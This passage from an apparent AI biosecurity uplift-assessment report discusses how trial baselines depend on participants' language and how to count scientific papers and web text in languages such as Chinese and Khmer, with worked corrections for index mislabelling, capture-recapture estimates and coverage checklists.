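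The participants were also unusual in ways unrelated to language. Most were undergraduates, and they scored about 115 on a test of nonverbal reasoning with a population average of 100. The 55.3% baseline for cell culture therefore comes from bright, well-educated people who read English and had a fully equipped laboratory.

Participants in the Scale AI trial may have been even stronger readers of English. Four of the ten people who answered its written questions had degrees in English, creative writing or communications. Amazon and Nemesys Insights asked people about their citizenship when they registered but did not publish the answers. Gupta and colleagues also report the differences between groups but not the control group's average ratings, so readers cannot tell how good the plans were without AI.

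*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends recording as much about each participant as ethics rules allow. First language and English reading level would be easy to record. Each trial would have too few second-language readers to show whether they or first-language readers gain more, but researchers could combine the data across trials.

### What carries over to another language

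The difficulty of a task should carry over fairly well to other languages, because cells need the same conditions everywhere. If most novices fail to join DNA even with the whole English-language web, most people who read only Khmer will probably fail too. The need for hands-on skill also carries over, although the means of acquiring it may not. A video can teach technique to someone who doesn't understand the narration, but that person still has to find the video. Where video matters more than text, Hannah's and Sophea's baselines may be closer than the amount of written material in each language would suggest.

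Task difficulty also limits how far apart two baselines can be. On Active Site's main outcome, the baseline was 6.6%, so a group with less to read in its own language could score at most 6.6 points lower. In cell culture, it could score up to 55 points lower. If a trial used only very hard tasks, the baselines in English and Khmer would be similar even if language made a great difference to easier work.

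Model errors carry over only partly from English to other languages. A model that recommends the wrong pieces of DNA in English may well do so in Khmer, and it may make further mistakes there. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written questions much less well than 2026 models do. This weakness would have been a particular problem for people who had never learned the technical terms.

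The control arm's success rate does not carry over to other populations, because it depends on who the participants are and what they can read. Within Active Site's internet group, where everyone had access to the same web, a participant who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had about twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. The group's success rate is a poor guide to how people who can read only a small part of the web would do.

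The measured uplift does not carry over either, as in the example of the L speakers. Suppose 30% of Khmer readers could culture cells without AI. If a model raised that to 60%, their uplift would be 30 points, about twice the Boston figure. If the model raised it only to 40%, their uplift would be 10 points, less than in Boston. The published trials are compatible with either result.

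## Counting the research literature in each language

Until a trial measures what people who read only Khmer, or only Chinese, can do without AI, researchers have to estimate that baseline partly from what those people could read. Research papers are the easiest material to count, because libraries, companies and governments have indexed them for decades. But most errors in these counts make the literature in languages other than English look smaller than it is, because international indexes leave out many of those papers and label many of the ones they include as English. An assessor who doesn't correct for this will set the baseline for those languages too low and overestimate uplift.

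### Choosing proxy topics

Researchers count papers on a proxy topic instead of the hazardous subject, assuming that the two literatures are spread across languages in much the same way. The proxy should be studied and taught in many countries, with a settled vocabulary and enough papers to give a usable count even in a small language. It should also require the same kind of learning as the task it stands for. Cell culture is a reasonable proxy for laboratory work because it combines book knowledge with skill at the bench, but it would be a poor proxy for writing software.

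Counting papers on a single topic is risky because countries specialise. Larivière, Pradier and Kozlowski (2025), in *Using OpenAlex to Assess Canadian Research Outputs*, found that Asian countries and Brazil concentrate more on the life and physical sciences than most Western countries do. Indexes also cover some fields better than others. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, looked for 1,987 leading Chinese-language journals in OpenAlex, a free index, and found 70% of the biology journals but only 34% of those in industrial technology. A search of OpenAlex would therefore miss a larger share of the Chinese-language literature on welding than on cell culture.

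Counting papers on four or five topics from different fields, such as cell culture, welding, water treatment and electric motor repair, would show how much each language's share depends on the topic. Researchers should choose the topics before they see any counts. If Korean accounts for 1% of papers on one topic and 6% on another, they should report the whole range, because they cannot know where the hazardous subject would fall within it.

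### Writing the search terms

Translating an English search with a dictionary can miss the terms researchers use. Most dictionary translations of the cell-culture term "passage" refer to corridors or extracts from books. Japanese cell biologists use *keidai*, a word for the succession of generations, which a translator without laboratory experience might not think of. English terms can also be ambiguous. "Subculture" is another word for passaging, but a search for it also finds sociology papers.

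A better method is to ask two specialists who trained in the language to list the terms they would use, and combine their lists. They can test the search on papers they already know. If it finds only 18 of 30 relevant papers, it is probably missing about 40% of the literature and needs more terms. They should also read a sample of the results to see how many are irrelevant. The English search needs the same test, or some of the apparent difference between languages will come from differences in search quality.

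Every search should include English terms too. Snijder and Kingsley explain in *Research Assessment Systems and the Effects of Publication Language* that Scopus and Web of Science, the two main commercial indexes, require journals in other languages to provide English titles and abstracts. Many of OpenAlex's Chinese records come from the English version of a Chinese database. A search in Chinese characters could miss those papers even though their full text is in Chinese.

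### How the index decides the answer

The measured share of research published in English varies greatly between indexes. The figures below for Web of Science and OpenAlex come from *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues). Those for Dimensions, another large database, come from *A smack of all neighbouring languages* (Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière, 2025).

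| Index | Years of publication | Share in English |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 2000–2020 | over 96% |
| OpenAlex, using its own labels | 2000–2020 | 75% |
| OpenAlex, after correction by hand | 2000–2020 | about 68% |
| Dimensions | 1990 | 93.9% |
| Dimensions | 2023 | 85.5% |

Languages other than English make up less than 4% of the literature by one of these figures and nearly a third by another. Most of the difference comes from which journals each index accepts. Web of Science selects journals partly by how often other researchers cite them, while OpenAlex tries to list everything. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) compares only records found in both, and each index labels over 99% of those as English. The other languages in OpenAlex are therefore mostly in journals that Web of Science leaves out. *Recalibrating the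 scope of scholarly publishing* describes 25,671 journals in 136 countries that use the same free publishing software and together publish in 60 languages. Snijder and Kingsley report that Web of Science indexed 1.2% of the journals using this software in 2022, and Scopus 5.7%.

The Dimensions figures probably overstate the share of papers in English. Pradier and colleagues took each paper's language from OpenAlex and matched the two databases by digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that publishers register for a paper. This excludes papers without a DOI and carries over OpenAlex's labelling errors. English's share has fallen since 1990 even though the number of English papers rose from about 877,000 to almost 5 million a year. Pradier and colleagues attribute part of the change in shares to better indexing of other languages. Indonesian grew most strikingly, from almost nothing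 to 2.69% of publications, after the Indonesian government told universities in 2014 to make their research freely available.

English is more dominant in technical subjects than in research as a whole. Pradier and colleagues found that nearly all papers in the natural sciences and engineering are in English, and a slightly smaller share in biology and medicine. In the social sciences and humanities the share is 89.9%, according to Research Information's *English dominance in scholarly publishing declines, new languages gain ground*, which reports on the final version of the study. All these shares exceed the 2023 total, perhaps because they cover the whole period since 1990. An assessor interested in laboratory techniques should therefore count papers on those techniques instead of using a figure for all of science.

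For estimating a baseline, the number of papers in a language usually matters more than the language's share of the world total. If 5% of 20,000 papers on a topic are in Chinese, a reader of Chinese still has 1,000 papers, far more than anyone could read in a week.

### National databases

An international index can miss much of China's research literature. Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared OpenAlex with Wanfang, one of China's three main journal databases, and found that OpenAlex listed 37% of the leading journals and only 24% of the articles those journals had published. In 2023, Chinese-language journals in the natural sciences published about 997,000 articles. Chinese researchers published about 729,000 in the journals of the Science Citation Index, which is part of Web of Science.

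The gaps also change over time. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, traced a strange rise and fall in China's output to one database, CNKI. It supplied 60–70% of OpenAlex's supposedly English papers from China between 2003 and 2011, and almost none by 2016. They suspect that CNKI had restricted access from abroad. Anyone relying on OpenAlex would think that much of Chinese publishing had stopped.

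*Anglicization of science in China* suggests that leaving out Chinese papers loses results that their authors have not also published in English. It covers 2.2 million publications from projects supported by China's main science funder, 66.2% in English and 33.8% in Chinese, and finds only a minor overlap in content between the two. This supports the Frontier Model Forum's argument that some technical knowledge is out of reach of people who search only in English.

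Other countries need different sources:

- **South Korea.** The Korea Citation Index offers its records openly. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) used those with a Korean abstract and found that 99.4% of the articles were in Korean. That selection under-represents science and engineering, where some journals publish abstracts only in English.
- **Japan.** J-GLOBAL and CiNii list Japanese research. J-GLOBAL also lists Chinese articles, sometimes once in English and once in Japanese, so researchers have to remove duplicates.
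- **Russia.** Web of Science has a separate Russian citation database, which a search of its main collection leaves out. Pradier and colleagues considered their own data on Russian too unreliable to report separately.
- **Latin America.** SciELO, Redalyc and Latindex cover journals in Spanish and Portuguese. Many of these journals have no DOIs and are easy to miss elsewhere.

A national index will add more papers for some countries than for others. Larivière and colleagues found that, for 2012 to 2023, OpenAlex had 123% more papers from Brazil than Scopus did, 33% more from Russia and 32% more from Japan, but 13% more from South Korea and 1% fewer from China. These are counts by country, and many of the extra papers may be in English. Still, the low figures for South Korea and China suggest that researchers would gain most from using national databases there. For Khmer, researchers may have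 to search university and journal websites one at a time.

Google Scholar finds many papers that other indexes lack, but it cannot replace them. In the test searches in *The Role of Google Scholar in Evidence Reviews*, it returned between 10% and 67% of what Web of Science found. It also shows only the first 1,000 results of any search.

### Correcting the language labels

Céspedes and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of OpenAlex's language labels. Fourteen people examined a sample of 6,836 articles from 2000 to 2020, opening the full text where they could, and verified the language of 5,747. They found that 14.7% were mislabeled.

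The team estimated that OpenAlex had labelled about 5.5 million Chinese, 4 million Russian and 3.6 million Korean articles as English, but far fewer English articles as Chinese or Russian. Correcting the labels raised the number of Russian articles by 186% and the number of Chinese articles by 93%. The French, German and Italian counts fell because many articles with those labels were in English.

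This happened because OpenAlex ran a language-detection program, langdetect, on the abstract, or on the title if there was no abstract. A Chinese paper with an English abstract was therefore likely to be labelled English. Zheng and colleagues sampled papers that OpenAlex had taken from CNKI and labelled English, and found that 99% were in Chinese. Langdetect also recognised only 55 languages, which did not include Serbian or Khmer, so a count of Khmer papers by label would have been zero however many OpenAlex held.

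#### A worked correction

Suppose a search returns 1,000 papers labelled English and 100 labelled Chinese. A hand check finds that 3% of the papers labelled English are really in Chinese, and that 63.7% of those labelled Chinese are. (Céspedes and colleagues found about these rates in OpenAlex as a whole.) The estimated number of Chinese papers is

1,000 × 0.03 + 100 × 0.637 = 30 + 63.7 ≈ 94

The total has barely changed from 100, but 30 of the Chinese papers, almost a third, were labelled English. A researcher who downloaded only the papers labelled Chinese would miss those 30 and collect 36 papers in other languages.

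The size of the correction depends on how many English papers there are. With 4,300 papers labelled English and the same error rates, the estimate would be 129 + 64 = 193, nearly twice the labelled number. This is about what happened in OpenAlex. Most of the hand-checking should go into papers labelled English, because a small error rate in a very large group can produce more errors than a large error rate in a small one. The sample also needs to be large. If 6 of 200 papers labelled English turn out to be Chinese, the estimated rate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 6%, or roughly 50 to 280 mislabelled Chinese papers among the 4,300.

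Researchers should also measure the error rates on their own topic and period. The 3% rate is an average over all English-labelled papers, most of which have nothing to do with China. It would be far too low for papers from Chinese institutions around 2010, and might be too high for those published today. Published checks can disagree. Zheng and colleagues found few mislabelled papers from South Korea, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 3.6 million. But they sampled only papers for which OpenAlex had recorded a Korean institution, so they may have missed many papers from local journals with incomplete records.

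#### What OpenAlex has changed

OpenAlex has since replaced its detection method as part of Walden, a rewrite of the whole system launched in late 2025. It based the new method on *Sorting the Babble in Babel*, in which Sainte-Marie, Kozlowski and colleagues (2025) compared several programs on hand-labelled papers. For most purposes they favoured running a program from the fastText family on the title alone, which was fast and found more of the papers in each language. According to OpenAlex, many more papers now have correct non-English labels, and some languages appear for the first time.

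In August 2026, OpenAlex's *Languages* page still named langdetect. This is probably out of date, because the page lists 180 languages, more than three times as many as langdetect can recognise. The page also states that the label gives the language of the title and abstract, which may differ from that of the full text.

That limitation matters more than the choice of program. A Chinese paper whose record has only an English title will still get an English label, however good the program is. To check the new method, OpenAlex reviewed a sample of works whose labels had changed and found that the new label was right in the vast majority of cases, but this sample could not include papers that kept the same wrong label. In the tests by Sainte-Marie and colleagues, the programs on average missed the largest shares of papers in Korean, Japanese, Chinese and Russian, the languages where undercounting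 was already a problem. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (2026) warns that the opposite error is also possible, because OpenAlex can label an English medical paper French or Italian if it contains many Latin names.

The corrected figure of 68% therefore describes the old database. OpenAlex added 190 million works with the rewrite, including datasets and software, so shares from before and after are not comparable. A new count needs its own hand check, which can start with papers whose title and abstract are in different detected languages. The Emerging Technology Observatory's free dataset, *Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex*, lists the two languages separately.

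### Estimating what no index lists

Some papers are in no index at all, but the overlap between two indexes gives a clue to how many. Suppose a search finds 200 papers in a national index and 120 in a global one, and 60 of these are in both. The researcher has seen 260 different papers. The national index contains 60 of the 120 papers in the global index, which is half. If it also contains half of all the papers that exist, there must be 400:

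200 × 120 ÷ 60 = 400

That leaves 140 papers in neither index. Ecologists devised this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up again in a second catch. In *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, Khabsa and Giles (2014) applied it to Google Scholar and Microsoft Academic Search. They estimated that the web held at least 114 million scholarly documents in English, of which Google Scholar had nearly 100 million. They did not estimate the number in any other language.

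*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* applies the method to medical records and states its assumptions. The population must be clearly defined, and researchers must be able to match records reliably. The two sources must also be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing in a given source. The study uses an adjusted formula, which gives 398 papers when applied here. The 95% confidence interval, about 340 to 456, accounts for chance but not for a failure of the assumptions.

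Indexes of research break the last two assumptions. A well-run journal with DOIs, English abstracts and a good website is likely to be in both indexes, while a small university journal may be in neither. Suppose the 200 and 120 papers came from the following literature:

| | Papers that exist | In the national index | In the global index | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established journals | 160 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
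| Small journals | 400 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 560 | 200 | 120 | 60 |

The totals are the same as before and still give an estimate of 400, but there are really 560 papers. Both indexes favour the established journals, so they overlap more than two independent indexes would, which makes the national index look more complete than it is. Separate estimates for the two kinds of journal give 100 × 80 ÷ 50 = 160 and 100 × 40 ÷ 10 = 400, which add up to the correct 560. Real journals do not divide so neatly, but estimating each type separately should still remove some of the error.

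*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* points out that researchers with only two indexes cannot directly test whether the indexes are independent. For this reason, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources. Where a language has only two, it is fairer to report "at least 400" than "400", although poor matching can make even that too high. If researchers miss 6 of the 60 shared papers, the estimate rises to 444. Such misses are likely when one index lists the title in Chinese and the other in English. Zhang, Cao and colleagues could match only 18% of OpenAlex's articles to Wanfang by DOI, but reached 90% by also comparing titles, journals and dates.

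The method is unreliable for very small literatures. If one index has 12 Khmer papers, another has 8, and one paper appears in both, the simple formula gives an estimated total of 96. A second shared paper would halve that to 48. For a literature this small, a local librarian could probably give a better estimate.

### What the papers cite

Citations show whether researchers in a language rely on one another's work or mainly on English. Pradier and colleagues analysed 1.48 billion references and found that 98.9% were to documents in English. That share is probably an overestimate, because databases often lack the reference lists of papers in other languages. Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that OpenAlex had references for only 7% of the articles in Chinese journals.

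The raw share of references that are in the same language as the citing paper is also misleading, because so much of the available literature is in English. To correct for this, Pradier and colleagues divide that share by the language's share of all publications. If half the references in one language's papers are to work in that language, and the language accounts for 10% of publications, the ratio is 5. English papers cite almost only English work, but their ratio shows no unusual preference because most of the literature is in English. More than a quarter of the references in Indonesian papers are to other Indonesian work. Indonesian made up only 2.69% of publications even in 2023, so its ratio is roughly 9 or more.

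A high ratio suggests that a language has a literature its own researchers find useful, which a paper count alone cannot show. That literature may still not be enough to learn from, because methods sections often leave out the details of a technique and refer the reader to an earlier paper. If that paper is in English, someone who reads only Indonesian learns which technique the researchers used but not how to carry it out.

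### Separating research papers from teaching material

Even when the details are there, research papers are a poor way to learn a technique, because researchers write them for colleagues who already know how to do it. A paper on a new drug may mention that the researchers passaged their cells every three days, but not how to loosen the cells or what to do when they die. Sophea would learn more from one good Khmer handbook than from a hundred such papers.

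Index categories do not separate the two kinds of text well. Larivière and colleagues note that OpenAlex treats everything in a journal as an article, including reviews and editorials, and about 19% of the documents that Céspedes and colleagues verified were not research articles. Researchers therefore need to draw a random sample of results in each language and have specialists sort it, for example into research reports, detailed protocols, teaching texts and irrelevant items.

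Counting only the papers that explain a technique to beginners can reverse a ranking of languages based on total papers. If one language has 1,000 papers on cell culture and 1% of them explain the technique to a beginner, its readers have 10 such texts. If another language has 200 papers and 10% of them are suitable for beginners, its readers have 20. After the first few good manuals, more texts with the same advice add little, so the difference between 10 and 20 may matter less than the difference between none and one.

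Journal indexes also miss much of the teaching material, because textbooks, theses and laboratory manuals often appear elsewhere. Books may be somewhat less likely than papers to be in English, since about 91% of references to whole books are to English-language ones, compared with 98.9% of all references. A library catalogue or a list of set texts from universities that teach in the language would be a better place to look for teaching material.

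Access also matters, and some smaller languages have an advantage there. *Recalibrating the scope of scholarly publishing* found that 84.2% of the journals it studied charge neither readers nor authors. Khabsa and Giles estimated in 2014 that 24% of English-language documents on the web were free to read. The first figure counts journals and the second counts documents, and open access has spread since 2014, so the gap today is probably smaller. But someone reading in English without a university library may still find much of the larger English literature behind a paywall. A count for a language-specific baseline should therefore record how many texts a person could read for free, separately from whether that person could also use papers in English.

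These indexes leave out YouTube, participants' favourite resource in the Active Site trial, and most of the web pages, forums and Wikipedia articles where a beginner would start.

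## Counting technical material on the web in each language

Nobody catalogues the web as libraries catalogue journals, so researchers who want to count technical pages usually start from a web corpus, a large collection of text copied from websites and cleaned by software. Most corpus builders want text for training AI models, so they may discard pages that would help a learner and keep others that wouldn't. A corpus can therefore show roughly how much text a language has, but not whether any of it explains technical tasks such as passaging cells.

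### How a page gets into a corpus

A corpus can lack web pages that any reader can open. If a college in Phnom Penh posts cell-culture instructions in Khmer, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of pages, first has to find them. Most open corpora rely on the non-profit Common Crawl, whose October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. That is only a sample of the web, and a crawler can easily miss a page that few sites link to. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data have "always been biased towards English content", and has tried to correct this by adding millions of addresses of pages in 130 less-represented languages. Website owners can also opt out of crawling. When Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, assembled the training text for a Swiss model, they removed pages from old crawls if the owner had opted out by January 2025.

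#### Identifying the language

A program then guesses each page's language. If it has no label for that language, the page is lost or labelled as another language. Otherwise the program gives its guess a confidence score, and the corpus builders set a minimum score for keeping a page. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe a corpus of 5 billion documents from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, covering 1,868 language-script pairs. For Swahili, they got the best training results with a minimum score of about 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili. The older corpus mC4 used a minimum of 0.7 for every language.

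These programs do much worse on web pages than on the clean text developers usually test them with. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had more than 80 volunteers label web text in 109 languages, then ran eight programs on it. GlotLID, the program behind FineWeb2, scored 96.5 out of 100 on professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covers. The two tests include different languages, so the drop is only approximate. The web score may also be too high, because the team used existing programs to find pages for the volunteers and so missed pages that no program recognises.

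Errors can make a small language look smaller or larger. *CHALIS* (2026) notes that programs often mistake a small language for a more prominent relative, partly because some sentences are correct in both. "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") is good Czech and good Slovak. The opposite error is rarer per page but can swamp a small corpus. Gilaki is spoken in northern Iran, where far more people write in Persian. Imagine a crawl with 1,000 Gilaki pages and 10 million Persian ones. A program that recognises 95% of the Gilaki pages and mislabels just 0.2% of the Persian ones produces

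950 real Gilaki pages + 20,000 Persian pages labelled Gilaki

so fewer than 5% of the "Gilaki" pages are in Gilaki. The real figure in FineWeb2 was lower still. Native speakers checked 2,000 documents and found that 2.1% were in the language. Penedo and colleagues then discarded documents that contained no distinctively Gilaki words, which raised the share to 27%. The same treatment hardly helped Moroccan Arabic, where the share rose from 1.75% to 4.14%. FineWeb2 lists 2.4 million documents in Moroccan Arabic, but at that rate fewer than 100,000 of them are.

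Some of these errors matter less to a reader than to a linguist. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) had fluent speakers check samples of another large corpus and estimated that 66–75% of the Bosnian documents were in a different language, mostly Serbian. The error rate was below 5% for most other languages checked. A Bosnian reader can understand Serbian, so a researcher estimating that reader's baseline should count the Serbian pages anyway.

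#### Removing duplicates and poor text

Crawlers save the same page many times, and websites copy one another, so corpus builders remove near-identical documents. Differences in how thoroughly they do this can distort comparisons between languages. HPLT 3.0 removes duplicates across all its crawls for most languages, but only within each crawl for English, Russian and Chinese, because a full comparison would take too much computing. A page that appears in ten crawls can count ten times in English but once in Khmer. For all languages, the previous version removed duplicates only within each crawl, and on average 52% of its text segments were unique, compared with 73% in HPLT 3.0.

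The last step discards text that looks poor, such as text that repeats itself or has few lines ending in punctuation. Rules tuned on English work badly in other languages, since Chinese words have fewer characters and German words have more. *DCAD-2000* (2025) criticises fixed thresholds for this reason. Penedo and colleagues set theirs separately for each language, but they developed their methods on nine languages and checked the results on five more, and Khmer was not among them. Even a well-adjusted filter might remove the college's page, because a numbered list of short steps looks more like a website's menu than an article. Penedo and colleagues also released a version of their corpus from before filtering, which is a better starting point for researchers looking for technical instructions.

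### How much text each language has

Estimates of English's share of the web range from a fifth to more than three quarters. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts websites, while Common Crawl counts the pages it has saved. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates the language of pages across the whole web. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), which gives the Common Crawl figure for July 2026, warns that counts of websites and pages are not counts of words.

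| What is counted | English share |
|---|---|
| Text in FineWeb2 and its English companion, FineWeb | 78% |
| Text in HPLT 3.0 | 55% |
| Websites, according to W3Techs | 49.6% |
| Pages in Common Crawl, July 2026 | 40.6% |
| Pages on the whole web, according to OBDILCI | 20.1% |

The 78% is partly due to deduplication, which FineWeb does within each crawl and FineWeb2 does across all crawls. OBDILCI's figure is low partly because it puts Chinese at 19.0%, whereas *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives Chinese 5.6% of Common Crawl's pages. This difference could arise because the crawler reaches few Chinese sites or because OBDILCI overestimates Chinese. An assessor should not estimate the size of a language's literature by multiplying any of these percentages by a guess at the size of the web.

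Counts within a single corpus are easier to compare. The table below uses FineWeb2's figures for five languages. Speaker numbers come from *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models in 30 languages, except the German figure, which is 1.6% of the world's population.

| Language | Speakers | Documents | Words | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | about 130 million | 496 million | 262 billion | 2,000 |
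| Tamil | 85 million | 5.5 million | 1.9 billion | 23 |
| Icelandic | 370,000 | 3.0 million | 1.7 billion | 4,600 |
| Basque | 750,000 | 1.6 million | 0.71 billion | 950 |
| Khmer | 17 million | 1.6 million | 0.67 billion | 39 |

German has a large amount of text on the web, Tamil a moderate amount and Khmer a small amount. Per speaker, however, Icelandic has more than twice as much text as German, and Tamil has less than Khmer. The total matters more for estimating a baseline, because one person reading a page doesn't stop others from reading it. An Icelandic student can search 3 million documents, no matter how few people speak the language. The amount of text per speaker is a better indicator of how much a community writes online, and therefore of how likely it is that someone has written about an uncommon subject.

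The unit of measurement can also mislead. Word counts for Khmer are estimates, because Khmer does not put spaces between words and software has to guess where each one ends. File size exaggerates the amount of Khmer text relative to Basque. In FineWeb2, Khmer takes up twice as much disk space for slightly fewer words, mainly because each Khmer letter takes more bytes to store. *M-GATE* reports that in March 2026 Basque had about five times Khmer's share of Common Crawl pages (0.049% against 0.009%), though the two languages have almost the same number of documents in FineWeb2. It warns that the program Common Crawl uses probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts.

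Much of the text in small languages also covers a narrow range of subjects. In 70% of FineWeb2's language-script pairs, more than half the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media supply 6.8% of Khmer pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages, but only 0.2% of Chinese pages. Apart from a few Wikipedia articles, none of this material teaches laboratory work. So if German has 300 times as many documents as Khmer, it probably has more than 300 times as many pages about cell culture.

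### From all text to technical text

The simplest way to find technical pages is to search a corpus for terms on the proxy topic, using lists from specialists who trained in the language, as for journal papers. Web pages need more checking than papers. In the larger European languages, sales descriptions are at least as common in HPLT 3.0 as news and other narrative, so many German pages that mention culture flasks will be sales pages for them. In Khmer, a search has to match strings of letters instead of whole words. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, provides an index of Common Crawl's April 2026 crawl that anyone can query by language, website and file type, so researchers can decide where to look without downloading the crawl.

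Keywords miss pages that use everyday words, such as "moving cells to a new bottle". A topic classifier, a program trained to recognise pages about a subject, can find some of these. Researchers can train it on labelled pages in several languages and apply it to others, but it will probably work best in languages with plenty of training text. They should therefore measure two rates by hand in each language: precision, the share of flagged pages that really are about the topic, and recall, the share of pages on the topic that the classifier flags. The corrected count is

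pages flagged × precision ÷ recall

Suppose the classifier flags 10,000 German pages and 100 Khmer ones. If precision and recall are both 90% in German, the corrected estimate is still 10,000. If precision is 80% and recall is 40% in Khmer, the corrected estimate is 100 × 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 200. The correction halves the ratio of German to Khmer pages, from 100 to 50.

Recall is the harder rate to measure because pages on cell culture are so rare that a random sample of unflagged pages may contain none. One solution, as with journal searches, is to test the classifier on pages that Khmer-speaking biologists already know. This probably overstates recall, since the pages people remember tend to be the clearest.

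HPLT 3.0 also labels documents in 104 languages by register, or type of text, such as a news report or a sales description. Combining these labels with a topic classifier would separate a news story about a new laboratory from a page that explains how to do laboratory work. The register labels need the same hand check in each language.

### A checklist of questions

Even an accurate count of technical pages does not show what someone could learn from them. A more direct measure is coverage, the share of items on a fixed checklist that a user can find and understand.

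For passaging, specialists might write 20 questions, such as how crowded the cells should be, how long the enzyme should stay on, what bacterial contamination looks like, and what a beginner should do if the cells do not reattach. The specialists should come from several countries and work from the task itself, because a list based on an American handbook would favour English pages, for instance by asking about a product that nobody sells in Cambodia. They should finish the list and an answer key before anyone searches.

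Researchers then retrieve the same number of pages in each language, say 50, and give them to raters who read that language but have no laboratory training, because a trained biologist would fill gaps from memory without noticing. The raters write down an answer to each question and mark the passage it came from, and a specialist compares the answer with the key. A page that gives the wrong incubation time does not count as covering the question. Using two raters for each language shows how much the result depends on the rater.

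If the Khmer pages answer 7 of the 20 questions and the English pages answer 19, coverage is 35% in Khmer and 95% in English. These figures are imprecise because there are only 20 questions. If the questions are treated as a sample of everything a beginner might need to know, the 95% confidence interval for the Khmer figure runs from about 15% to 59%. Researchers should also publish which questions went unanswered, because a student needs the enzyme time more than the history of the technique.

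A little probability shows why coverage and word counts come apart. Suppose each page has a chance *p* of answering a given question, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* pages answers it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a basic question that 5% of pages answer, 20 pages give a 64% chance of finding the answer and 100 pages give 99%, so another 10,000 pages would add almost nothing. For an unusual problem that one page in a thousand mentions, 100 pages give a 10% chance of finding an answer, while 10,000 pages make finding it nearly certain. Real pages duplicate one another's content, so the number of useful pages is smaller than the total.

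This suggests that the size of the English web gives Hannah little advantage in learning the standard procedure, since a few good Khmer pages could teach it to Sophea just as well. It helps Hannah much more when something unexpected goes wrong. Assessors should therefore report coverage separately for basic instructions and for troubleshooting. If coverage differs between the two as much as this calculation implies, a model that only gave the standard procedure would help Sophea less than one that could work out why her cells had died.

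### Research cited on Wikipedia

Wikipedia offers a second measure that does not depend on a crawler. *Evaluating the diversity of scientific discourse on twenty-one multilingual Wikipedias* (Taylor, Proven and Areia, 2025) counts the different research publications that each edition cited in August 2022. The English edition cited about 2.0 million, which is about 7 times as many as the Arabic edition (303,000) and about 18 times as many as the Persian (113,000).

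The results do not follow the amount of text in each language. Arabic Wikipedia cites more publications than German Wikipedia (279,000), although FineWeb2 has eight times as many words in German as in Standard Arabic. FineWeb2 also has more Persian than Standard Arabic. An assessor would rank these three languages differently depending on which measure they used.

The overlap in citations between Wikipedia editions helps show what a reader would miss by using only one. English Wikipedia cites 75% of the publications cited in the Arabic edition and 72% of those in the Persian edition, but only 32% of those in the German edition. Together, the other 20 editions cite about 1.45 million publications that English Wikipedia does not. Taylor and colleagues conclude that these editions are not just translations or subsets of the English one. However, English readers can find most of the research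 cited in the Arabic and Persian editions through English Wikipedia.

The study has several gaps as a measure of technical material. It does not separate journal articles from books and chapters. It also does not look at the pages that contain the citations, so a biography of a biologist can count as much as an explanation of the biologist's method. A Persian article may cite an English paper that its readers cannot use, or explain a technique well without citing anything. The data predate ChatGPT, and they leave out Khmer and most other small languages, because the study required at least 10,000 citations and its data source covers only editions with more than 1,000 active editors.

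Researchers could fix some of this by counting citations only in articles on the proxy topics. Giving those articles to the checklist raters would be even more useful. An edition with three good articles on cell culture may help a beginner more than one with many more citations in articles on other topics.

### Machine-made pages

Some pages in a corpus are machine-translated or written by chatbots. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimated that 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was higher in English than in other languages, and higher on the least connected websites, such as those of small businesses (27.5%), than on the most connected (11.6%). A current count of pages therefore overstates how much people have written,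 probably most of all in English.

The evidence is weaker for languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors on English pages, but did not run one of them on non-English pages because it caught only 15% of AI-written text in a test on other languages. They also applied a single error correction to all non-English languages, using test texts from nine languages. Their overall result may therefore be accurate but wrong for a particular language, such as Khmer.

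The amount of machine-translated text is harder to estimate. The fluent speakers who checked HPLT 3.0 marked text as unnatural if it contained lists of search terms, a lot of boilerplate or very obvious machine translation. The estimated share of unnatural text was 24–30% for Czech, 13–23% for Japanese and at most 5% for Yoruba. But one Czech reader marked 34% of documents and another only 1%, and all the readers would have missed good machine translation. The figures show that the share of unnatural text varies between languages, but they don't measure how much of the web is machine-translated.

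Whether to exclude such pages depends on the baseline. A machine-translated page that Sophea can follow helps her as much as any other, so it should count towards coverage. For a baseline frozen before chatbots, researchers should use a crawl from 2021 or earlier. Running the same checklist on old and new crawls would show whether the large amount of AI text answers more of a beginner's questions or only repeats answers to the easy ones.

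### PDFs, private groups and video

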